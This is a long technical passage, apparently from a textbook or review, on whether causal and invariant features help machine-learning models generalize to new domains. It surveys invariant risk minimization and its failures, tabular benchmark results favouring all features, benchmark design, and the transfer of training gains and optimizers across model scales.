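*Invariant causal prediction*, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, tests sets of variables. For each set, an analyst uses it to predict the label in every domain and compares the errors. A set passes if its errors have the same distribution in every domain, as they should if the set contains exactly the label's direct causes. The method keeps only variables that appear in every passing set. This makes it cautious, and in simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues it often left out true causes.

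The number of sets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which single pixels are not. It can even reject the true cause, as it does in the example with X₁ and X₂, because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in another.

*Invariant risk minimization* is meant for inputs such as images. It looks for a set of features computed by the network, called a representation, for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. With common losses, this means that inputs with the same representation have the same average label in every training domain. In the colored digits, shape meets this condition because it matches the label 75% of the time in both training sets, while color does not because it matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.

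Searching over all representations and classifiers is too hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead. They train a network f to minimize

sum over e of R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)².

The penalty is zero if no domain's loss would fall when the network's output is multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. Suppose the label, shape and color each take the values +1 and −1, and the loss is squared error. The best multiple of color is 0.6 in the first training domain and 0.8 in the second, so the only multiple of color that avoids the penalty is zero. The best multiple of shape is 0.5 in both domains, so a network that outputs 0.5 times shape also avoids it. A large λ makes avoiding the penalty more important than a low training error.

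The resulting network reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test. But Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original experiment used test accuracy to choose the network's settings. When they used the training objective to choose instead, the network had a higher test loss than one that always outputs zero. A developer with no data from the target would face this problem.

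Both methods also depend on how someone divides the data into domains. Two random halves of a dataset do not differ, so every feature looks stable. Dividing the data by an effect of the label can create differences, but it can also destroy the stable relationship the methods are meant to find.

### How invariant risk minimization fails

The penalty is weaker than the requirement it replaces. Kamath and colleagues show this with an example that has two features, shape and color. Shape matches the label 90% of the time, while color matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training sets and 10% at test. The table gives the strength of each predictor's output, and the output's sign is always the one that shape suggests.

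| Method | Output when color agrees with shape | Output when it disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full requirement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalty only, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalized predictor depends on color more than the one from ordinary training. When it outputs 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in one training domain and 0.50 in the other, so it fails the full requirement. But the penalty is zero because multiplying all its outputs by a constant would not help in either domain. Adding more training domains does not change the result as long as color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each. All three predictors in this example follow shape and are right 90% of the time, so the damage is only to confidence. When Kamath and colleagues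 trained real networks on images of this kind, the penalty gave about the same test loss as ordinary training.

Small samples can also make useful features look unstable across domains. In a case with three training domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates at which shape and color disagree with the label by at most half a percentage point, about as much as sampling might. With the penalty at full strength, the best predictor then always output zero, because no useful feature was still exactly stable.

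Too few domains can also make unstable features look stable. Suppose two unstable features average 1 and 3 among positive cases in one domain, and 3 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative cases. Their sum averages 4 among positive cases in both domains, so if the noise is the same, it predicts the label equally well in each. In a third domain where both averages are −2, the sum predicts the wrong label.

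Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this is a general problem. In their linear model, the method finds the right predictor if there are more training domains than unstable features. Otherwise, provided the domains are not redundant, some predictor that uses unstable features passes the test and has a lower training error than the right one. Images may have hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets have that many domains.

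For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, and it agrees with the ideal predictor on almost all training data. In a domain far from the training domains, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and if the unstable relationships reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that a predictor with a low penalty can fail to transfer, but not that training will find such a predictor. They add that if the training domains cover all the expected variation, ordinary training should do just as well.

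The search for stability can also remove information that a model needs. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a model can generalize only if its representation keeps all the information about the causes of the label. Methods that force representations to look alike across domains may discard some of it. They also argue that nobody can verify the conditions that would guarantee generalization with only a few training domains.

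### Ignoring a chosen attribute

Sometimes a developer already knows what should not affect a prediction. For example, replacing a comedy actor's name in a film review with that of a romance actor should not change the predicted rating. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this precisely. Let Z be the attribute that should not matter, here the film's genre, and let X(z) be the text that the reviewer would have written if Z had been z. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when changing Z alone never changes its output:

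f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), whichever two genres z and z′ are.

Nobody observes both versions of a review, but a developer can check some consequences of the definition in data from a single domain if the data include Z. The causal graph determines which consequence to check. If the label causes the text, as a reviewer's rating does, predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same label. The text may instead cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. In that case, if a hidden variable affects both Z and the votes, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

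Enforcing the wrong condition can make a predictor less accurate. Suppose 70% of comedies and 30% of horror films get positive ratings, and a predictor correctly identifies 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews in both genres. It predicts a positive rating for 66% of comedies and 34% of horror films. Its predictions are independent of genre among films with the same rating, which is the right condition here. Forcing it to predict positive ratings equally often for both genres would cause more mistakes.

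Veitch and colleagues added each condition as a penalty when they trained a language model on Amazon reviews. In one test, where the label caused the text, they attached an irrelevant marker to common words. Switching the marker changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the right penalty and in at least 2.8% with the wrong one. In another test, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than no penalty did.

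The approach also guarantees that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the source domain is the best such predictor in the target domain, if only the noncausal association between Z and the label changes and the labels are as common as before. If the text causes the label and there is a hidden variable, that variable's effect on the label must also simply add to the text's effect. The guarantee covers predictors that use effects of the label as features, which a rule of using only direct causes would exclude.

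But it compares only predictors that ignore Z, and a predictor that uses Z may do better everywhere. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more useful review, so enthusiasm would help predict helpfulness on any site. A predictor can also pass the check without being invariant, because the check compares groups of reviews and invariance must hold for each review.

### Bounding the error

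When the target error depends on a mechanism that may change, the source data may still limit how large that error can be. Jalaldoust and colleagues call this *partial transportability*. They consider every set of causal models that fits both the source data and the selection diagram, and look for the highest target error among them.

For the colored digits, we can calculate this by hand. Suppose shape matches the label 75% of the time and color matches it 85% of the time. A predictor that answers "1" only if both indicate 1 misses 1 − 0.75 × 0.85 = 36% of the images labeled 1 and wrongly answers "1" for 0.25 × 0.15 = 4% of the others. If the two labels are equally common, its average error is 20%.

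In the target, color may depend on the label in any way, while shape still matches the label 75% of the time. If color always matches the label, the predictor misses 25% of the images labeled 1 and gets all the others right, for an error of 12.5%. If color never matches, it misses every image labeled 1 and wrongly predicts 1 for 25% of the others, for an error of 62.5%. The target error must lie between these two values. More source data would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about how color relates to the label in the target.

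With hidden variables, finding a predictor's largest possible target error requires a computer. If a cause and a label each take two values, the label can respond to the cause in only four ways: always 0, always 1, the same value or the opposite one. Hidden variables can influence the label only by determining which of the four applies. A program can therefore search for the response probabilities that maximize the target error, while requiring every source model to reproduce its data and every shared mechanism to have the same probabilities wherever it is shared.

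For images, Jalaldoust and colleagues replaced the probabilities with neural networks. On the colored digits, they found worst-case errors of about 95% for ordinary training, 65% for invariant risk minimization and 25% for a model given only gray images. They also trained a classifier against the worst domains the search found, and its worst-case error was also 25%. This classifier had an advantage over the other methods because it used a diagram showing which mechanism could change.

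A bound from such a search is too low if the search misses the worst domain. In the earlier example, the reported worst-case error for the predictor that uses Z is about 5%. But the diagram lets both the direct causes and W change, so W could disagree with the label almost always, and the error would then approach 10%.

A bound may be necessary even under covariate shift if the model uses only a summary of the features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, give the example of a model whose only input is the number of features present. Suppose a disease has a probability of 20%, 50% or 70%, depending on which one of three symptoms a patient has. For a patient with exactly one symptom, the count only narrows the probability in the target to between 20% and 70%, but a model given the specific symptom can predict the exact probability.

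Two papers from 2025 extend this work. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* describes an algorithm that bounds the effects of actions in a new setting, for use by a program that learns which action to take by trial and error. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim ask what a developer can do with a few labeled examples from the target.

They show that a mechanism can carry over even when no set of features has a stable relationship with the label. In their example, three features and the label are digits from 0 to 9. The label is X₁ − X₂ in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target, counting in a circle so that −1 becomes 9, and noise changes it 9% of the time. A method that looks for stable features would find none. But the function is the same in both domains, so a developer can learn subtraction from the source and then only needs to find which features to subtract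 in the target.

There are six ways to choose two of the three features in order. If the features are independent and all digits are equally common, the right choice predicts 91% of target labels and each wrong choice at most about 20%. A few dozen labeled examples would therefore almost certainly identify the right one. The same approach works for functions that combine several learned steps, but the number of examples needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. The approach also assumes that the source contains every step and that no hidden variable affects both the features and the label.

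## Checking causal predictions of transfer against real data

Predicting a label from its direct causes guards against the worst case only if the dataset records all of those causes and the mechanism that produces the label stays the same. Real datasets may meet neither condition, and real changes may be far milder than the worst case.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on all available features with models trained only on causal features. On all 16 prediction tasks they tested, the models trained on all features did at least as well in new domains.

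### How Nastl and Hardt sorted and tested features

Each task is to use a table of data to predict a yes-or-no label, such as whether a person has diabetes, earns more than $56,000 a year, or will die during a hospital stay. Fourteen of the tasks come from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). The data for each task fall into domains, such as regions, schools or types of health insurance. Nastl and Hardt tested every model *in domain*, on new cases from the domains used in training, and *out of domain*, on cases from a domain left out of training. For income, the domain left out was New England.

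They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort features. The table shows their rules and how they applied them to diabetes, where the domains are racial groups.

| Group | Rule | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the label, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, past smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal | Causal, or affects the label but may also be affected by it, or plausibly affects it | The four above and 13 more, including weight, diet, exercise and income |
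| Anti-causal | The label almost certainly affects it, and the reverse is hard to argue | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke, a recent cholesterol check, health insurance |
| Other | No clear causal link | State, survey year |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight, so obesity is classified as only arguably causal. Health insurance is anti-causal because diabetes is expensive to treat, so people who have it have a reason to get coverage. The strict rule excludes features that might be effects of diabetes, but it also excludes some of the main causes. The causal group therefore does not meet the theory's requirement that a model's features include every direct cause. The arguably causal group comes closer but may include some effects.

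For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had enough training domains for methods that need several. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each kind and kept the one with the best accuracy on in-domain validation data. They did not tune on the unseen domain, so their procedure matches the situation of a developer with no data from the target. They also added the best result TableShift's developers observed on each task, which may have slightly favored the full feature set. The main comparison used 42,000 models.

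### The results

On all 16 tasks, models trained on all features had the highest accuracy both in and out of domain, up to the margin of error. Models trained on the arguably causal features matched or beat those trained on only the causal features on every task. On seven tasks, models trained on only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

The size of the advantage varied widely, as two of the tasks show. The last two rows of the table come from a neural network that Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues later tuned on the same tasks (*When Shift Happens*, 2025).

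| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causal, arguably causal and all features | 4, 17, 25 | 4, 15, 23 |
| Out-of-domain accuracy across feature sets, including a constant guess | About 82.5% to 83.5% | About 60% to just over 80% |
| Tuned network, in domain | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| Tuned network, out of domain | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The choice of features could change accuracy by about 20 percentage points for income but only about one point for diabetes, because predicting "no diabetes" for everyone is already right more than 80% of the time. A count of 16 wins out of 16 gives both tasks the same weight.

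Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, models using all features lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models using causal features. Causal features gave the smaller drop only for hospital deaths, where the model predicted the same outcome for every patient. Such a model can have a small drop and still be useless, so developers should also compare accuracy in the new domain.

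Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better in domain than a constant guess, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks.

On the eight tasks with enough domains, invariant risk minimization and four related methods that search for stable relationships never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. In Reddy and colleagues' tuned runs, invariant risk minimization scored 60.2% on out-of-domain income data with no variation across five seeds, which suggests it predicted the same label for everyone. Programs that infer causes from data usually found none. One, the PC algorithm, listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, the reverse of Nastl and Hardt's reading of the medical literature.

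Since some features were probably in the wrong group, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with single features added or removed. They also tried 500 random sets of features on each of 14 tasks. Some sets transferred better than the full set of features on only one task, ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. All of those sets left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is a causal feature because it clearly affects whether students answer correctly, but the mix of skills differs greatly between schools.

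Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory" and conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the change was large and affected nothing except the anti-causal features.

### Images and later benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar result with images in 2020. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared invariant risk minimization and other methods designed to outperform ordinary training on new domains. None of them systematically did so under realistic conditions.

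On later benchmarks, most domain generalization methods have usually done no better than ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most only match it on WILDS, a more difficult collection of datasets. The paper's own method, which uses causal ideas to design the network, improved on ordinary training on almost all of the WILDS datasets tested. Individual methods can therefore help, but a developer cannot count on an advantage just because a method is designed to use stable features.

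### More features carry more information

Part of the explanation applies even without a change of domain. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) studied which features a model needs when the data do not change. In a causal graph, the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the label is the *Markov boundary*. It consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A model restricted to the label's causes lacks the direct effects and their other direct causes.

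Leaving out a feature from the boundary usually costs more than including a useless one. In linear regression with n examples and p features that include the whole boundary, the expected error above the minimum is

σ²p / (n − p − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 examples, going from 5 features to 25 raises the error by about 0.02. Omitting a feature that explains 0.1 of the label's variance, and that the others cannot replace, raises it by about 0.1. More data reduces the first cost but not the second. The income task has almost a million training examples, so 20 useless columns would cost next to nothing.

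Wan and colleagues confirmed this asymmetry on 3,450 simulated datasets. Knowing the true boundary helped some models, reducing the typical error by 35% for one form of linear regression but by only 4% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees that already ignores many useless features. When the boundary had to be estimated from data, models using the estimated set rarely beat models using every feature.

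This explains why models that use all features predict best in domain. They will also predict best out of domain if the relationships between the features and the target stay roughly the same. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this may often be true of tabular data. If two domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best prediction for each kind is the same in both.

Other research suggests that the relationships themselves often change. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), image data usually changes mainly in P(x), because people label different images consistently. In tables, P(y | x) often changes too, because important variables are missing. The paper extends Liu and colleagues' 2023 study of tabular data to 7,650 source-target pairs.

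The two views can be reconciled because the most accurate prediction depends only on which label is more likely. If the probability that a certain kind of person has a high income falls from 80% in one state to 60% in another, P(y | x) has changed a lot, but "high income" is still the best prediction. The same change would matter for a model that has to report accurate probabilities, because its estimate of 80% would now be wrong.

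### Hidden confounders and stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to unrecorded confounders that differ between domains. A feature that does not cause the label may still carry information about such a confounder, so removing the feature leaves the model with less information when the confounder shifts.

Suppose a model predicts which households receive food stamps from data that do not record whether a household is in financial trouble. Among households with the same causal features, 70% of those in trouble receive food stamps, compared with 10% of the others. The share of households in trouble is 30% in the source and 80% in the target. The data do record whether several generations live together, which has no effect on receiving food stamps but correctly indicates financial trouble 90% of the time.

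| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Households that receive food stamps | 28% | 58% |
| Among those marked by the stand-in | 58% | 68% |
| Among the others | 13% | 28% |
| Accuracy without the stand-in | 72% | 42% |
| Accuracy with the stand-in | 77% | 69% |

Without the stand-in, the model predicts "no" for every household. With it, the model predicts "yes" for the marked households, which adds five points in the source and 27 in the target. The stand-in also makes the relationship between features and label more stable, because the rates within the two groups change less than the overall rate. Reddy and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues had recommended collecting additional features for this reason.

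But the benefit depends on the stand-in keeping its connection to the confounder. If living together correctly indicated financial trouble only 10% of the time in the target, accuracy with the stand-in would be 31%, lower than without it.

Several of Nastl and Hardt's results fit this explanation. Removing a household member's relationship to the head of the household made food-stamp predictions significantly worse in the new domain, and removing the state of residence did the same for high blood pressure. Neither feature seems to cause the label directly, but both may indicate people's economic circumstances.

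Reddy and colleagues' own accuracy figures are less decisive. For XGBoost, average out-of-domain accuracy rose from 69.9% with causal features to 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Nearly all of the gain came from adding features that may well be causes, so missing causes could explain the lower accuracy of the causal set just as well as missing stand-ins could. For a plain neural network, average accuracy fell from 73.8% with arguably causal features to 73.3% with all features. These averages are over five random hyperparameter settings, so better tuning might change such small differences.

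They also measured how much four distributions differ between domains: those of the features, the labels, the features given the label, and the label given the features. All four differed in all eight datasets they checked, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. Other changes could produce the same pattern, such as a change in the population combined with a change in the rule for assigning labels.

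Some of these measurements cannot be right. For a yes-or-no label, the shift in the label given the features cannot exceed 1 bit, but seven of the eight reported values are between 1.88 and 2.13. The four quantities must also satisfy

shift in x + shift in y given x = shift in y + shift in x given y.

For diabetes, the other three values imply 0.048 + 0.032 − 0.022 = 0.058, but the reported value is 2.132. The same calculation gives between 0.02 and 0.42 for the eight datasets. If the other measurements are about right, the relationship between features and label changes, but much less than the published table shows.

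The same equation limits one of the paper's theorems, which supports learning a separate relationship for each domain. For features that cause the label, the proof assumes that the features shift at least as much once the label is known, and that the label shifts no more once the features are known. Both assumptions can hold only if knowing one doesn't change how much the other shifts, so the theorem covers a special case. The argument about stand-ins does not depend on this theorem.

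### Were the causal features stable?

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. For many features in the causal groups, such as race and place of birth for income, or age and poor vision for public health insurance, the relationship with the label changed a lot between domains. It hardly changed for many non-causal features.

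Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or faced hidden confounders. A third possibility is that the features did not include all of the label's direct causes. In theory, the label has a stable relationship with all its direct causes taken together, but not necessarily with each one alone. For example, place of birth may affect income differently in a region with different jobs, even if the full mechanism is the same.

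They also ran a simulation to show when causal features win. The label follows

y = ax + s·br + noise,

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the non-causal ones. In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better, and when s was −1, the model with only x did. Strictly speaking, the equation makes r a cause of y too, but it still shows what happens when a relationship reverses.

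Suppose r is a single non-causal feature, unrelated to x, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that b and the noise variance are both 1. With plenty of training data, the model with both features has a mean squared error of (1 − s)² + 1, and the model with only x has an error of s² + 1. These are equal at s = ½, so in this example r is worth keeping until its relationship with the label has lost half its strength.

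### Do the benchmarks contain harmful changes?

A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may classify any animal on grass as a cow, as Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* explains. A test set in which cows still stand on grass would not reveal the mistake. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most of the popular benchmarks fail to reveal this kind of mistake.

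Their evidence is a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, in which models with higher in-domain accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-domain accuracy. The paper *Accuracy on the Line* found strong correlations of this kind in several image collections, including satellite and wildlife photographs.

The colored digits from the previous section show why the pattern is informative. If color still matches the label 80% of the time in the new domain, a model that follows color beats one that follows shape in both domains, and accuracy is on the line. If color matches only 10% of the time, the model that follows color is still better in training but far worse in the new domain. Salaudeen shows in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark tests reliance on non-causal features if their correlations with the label reverse, or become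 weak enough, in the new domain. Benchmarks that meet this condition do not show accuracy on the line.

The 2026 conference version of the benchmark paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reports that most leading datasets still show the accuracy-on-the-line pattern. It recommends building benchmarks from events that disrupt ordinary relationships, such as a pandemic.

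This is a good reason not to conclude from these benchmarks that non-causal features are safe. Whether the benchmarks are "misspecified" depends on what they are for. Someone designing a method to resist reversed correlations needs data in which correlations reverse, but a developer who wants to know what usually happens when a model is used in another state needs data with typical changes. The differences between states in Nastl and Hardt's tasks are real. If harmful reversals are missing from them because such reversals are rare, the developer benefits from knowing that.

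Averages can also hide reversals. For example, if a new model loses 3 points of accuracy on 55% of images and gains 12 on the rest, its overall accuracy still rises by 3.75 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found contained more than half of the out-of-domain test set.

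A search for examples on which better models fail will find some by chance. The researchers report that the groups they found are coherent in meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer who finds such a group should still check whether the pattern holds for models not used in the search. If it does, anyone whose cases resemble that group should not choose a model by its overall score.

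### Causal structure as a guide

*CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Nastl and Hardt. It describes a system that builds new features by combining existing ones, for instance by multiplying or dividing them. The system first estimates a causal graph and sorts features into direct causes of the label, indirect causes and others. It then learns by trial and error which combinations improve predictions, with an extra reward for using likely causes. When the data changed, its performance dropped up to four times less than that of a similar system without causal guidance.

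CAFE also significantly beat earlier systems on 14 of 15 datasets, so its smaller drop did not come from starting with poor performance. The comparison is between two ways of building features, not between causal features and all features, and CAFE can still use non-causal features if they help enough. The result supports using causal knowledge to decide which features to try first, while Nastl and Hardt's results count against using it to decide which to delete. "Up to four times" is the best case. The analysis behind CAFE also assumes no hidden confounders and that the mechanisms stay the same.

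*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports that constraints which help a model learn the true causal structure can also improve its predictions when the correlations among features change.

### Choosing features for an expected change

Using all features is the better default for tabular data. To remove one, a developer needs a specific reason to expect its relationship with the label to change.

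| Expected change | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Some kinds of cases become more common, but the source has plenty of each | All features |
| A hidden cause becomes more common, and the features that indicate it still do | All features |
| A non-causal relationship weakens slightly | All features |
| A non-causal relationship reverses or mostly disappears | Causal features, or all features except the affected ones |
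| An important cause is missing from the data | All features, unless the stand-ins for it will change |
| A new instrument or record system changes what a feature means | Features redefined so that they mean the same in both settings |
| People will use the predictions to change how they treat cases | A causal model that includes the treatment |

Nastl and Hardt give real examples of the last two rows. After a hospital database changed its record system in 2008, models trained on the raw measurements became much less accurate, but models stayed accurate when researchers had grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

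In the other example, researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Treating them at home would remove the care that had lowered their death rate. Keeping only causal features would not solve this, because asthma does affect the risk of death. The model has to predict the risk of death under home treatment.

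To check the choice, a developer can hold out a domain that resembles the expected change:

1. Choose the domain for the change it contains. For a model that will run next year, hold out the latest year. For one that will move to new hospitals, hold out whole hospitals, not random patients.
2. Train models with all features, with plausible causes only, and with all features except those expected to change. Give each the same number of hyperparameter settings, and tune them without the held-out domain.
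3. Compare accuracy in the held-out domain, alongside a constant guess. If two models differ in whether they are right on 10% of cases, 1,000 cases give a standard error of about one point for the difference in accuracy, and 10,000 cases give about 0.3.
4. Repeat with other domains held out. Even a million cases from one hospital show the effect of only one change.
5. Look at important subgroups separately, and check whether models that do better in domain do worse on any of them.
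6. If the results determine the final choice of features, use another untouched domain to estimate how accurate the chosen model will be.

The check cannot detect a change that is absent from all the available domains. If a developer expects a reversal that has never happened, they can simulate it by altering the suspect feature in the test data, then estimate how likely the reversal is. In the food-stamp example, the stand-in raises accuracy by 27 points if it keeps its meaning and lowers it by 11 if its meaning reverses. Keeping the stand-in therefore gives higher expected accuracy if the probability of a reversal is below 27/38, or about 71%.

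## Carrying a training result to larger models and other codebases

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they test changes to the training method on much smaller ones. They may then use a gain measured at 100 million parameters to decide how to train a model with 100 billion. The two settings differ in model size, and often in data, code and tuning, any of which can be an effect modifier.

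Model size affects the loss directly, so the selection diagram has an arrow from S to the outcome. We can therefore predict the gain in a large run from small runs only if the gain is constant on some measurement scale or follows a trend that continues past the sizes tested. The small and large runs also have to match in everything else that modifies the gain, including training tokens per parameter, the data mix, the code, and how close each version is to its best hyperparameters.

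### Compute-equivalent gain

The most common scale for such comparisons is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function f. If the old method uses computation C, the new method reaches the same performance with

C / f(C).

Here f is the compute multiple from earlier examples, written as a function because it may change with scale. If f is constant, one small experiment is enough to measure it.

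Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each component improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying these factors by the gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers predicts a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain of the modern transformer over an LSTM was 7.9-fold.

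Almost all of this shortfall comes from four changes that researchers made to the transformer after 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 3.55, but together they gave only 1.33. Part of this difference arises because the separate gains come from single training runs, while the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In single runs, the four changes together gave 2.7, so on a like-for-like comparison, multiplying overstates the total by about 30%.

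Even 21.7 is far below 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles the gap.

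An experiment at a single small size would not have shown this. Extending the curves to the amount of computation that developers used in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, of which the move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. In an earlier version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930.

The total is uncertain because the extrapolation is long. At 40 training tokens per parameter, the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10²², more than 60,000 times as much. Even with the curves fixed at their measured values for 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The exponent for transformers without the four later changes was 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from those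 changes as constant. But even this small difference would raise the gain by about 60% over a 60,000-fold increase in operations.

Differences in tuning could also distort the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. If the LSTMs' hyperparameters got worse as the models grew, the LSTM curve would be too flat, making the gap appear to widen. There is good evidence that the gap widens within the tested range, but the figure of 3,360 is closer to a scenario than a measurement.

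The gain also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers with one fixed improvement seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when measured against LSTMs, but the gain stays at a factor of 2 when the baseline is transformers without the improvement. A developer who already uses transformers should expect only the factor of 2.

### Do new optimizers lose their advantage?

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's weights. Most developers of language models have used AdamW, which scales the change to each weight separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat each matrix of weights as a whole. Researchers who introduced new optimizers often claimed that these trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

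Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten of these optimizers with AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Many earlier papers had used a weak AdamW baseline, with settings taken from the GPT-3 recipe. They found that tuning the learning rate alone made that recipe up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model, so an untuned baseline could account for an entire claimed speedup.

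They then tuned every optimizer separately on models with up to 520 million parameters, and no speedup exceeded 1.4x. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted the best hyperparameters from the smaller models, and the speedup of Muon and Soap fell to about 1.1x. From curves fitted to 16 runs, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested 11 optimizers on models with up to 720 million parameters and got a different ranking. At the largest size, AdEMAMix and MARS, two methods that build on AdamW, were clearly the best. Wen and colleagues had found Muon faster than MARS.

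Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. MARS reduces gradient noise, which should help most with small batches, and Semenov's team tuned most thoroughly with small batches. But Semenov's team found that MARS did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens, improved with larger ones and was near the top with a million. The difference in learning rates is a more plausible explanation. Semenov's team carried learning rates over from smaller models and used 0.001 to 0.002 at the largest size, while Wen and colleagues searched again at 520 million parameters and mostly found values of 0.004 to 0.008.

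If the best hyperparameters change with model size, an optimizer can also seem to lose its advantage because its settings no longer suit the larger model. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned four optimizers on a model with 190 million parameters and used formulas to rescale the settings for larger models. The formulas adjust the learning rate separately for each type of layer and make *weight decay* inversely proportional to the model's width. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

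With this rescaling, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared with fixed settings. When Qiu and colleagues rescaled Muon by a rule that works well for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. Doubling or halving the rescaled settings for the larger models never lowered the loss.

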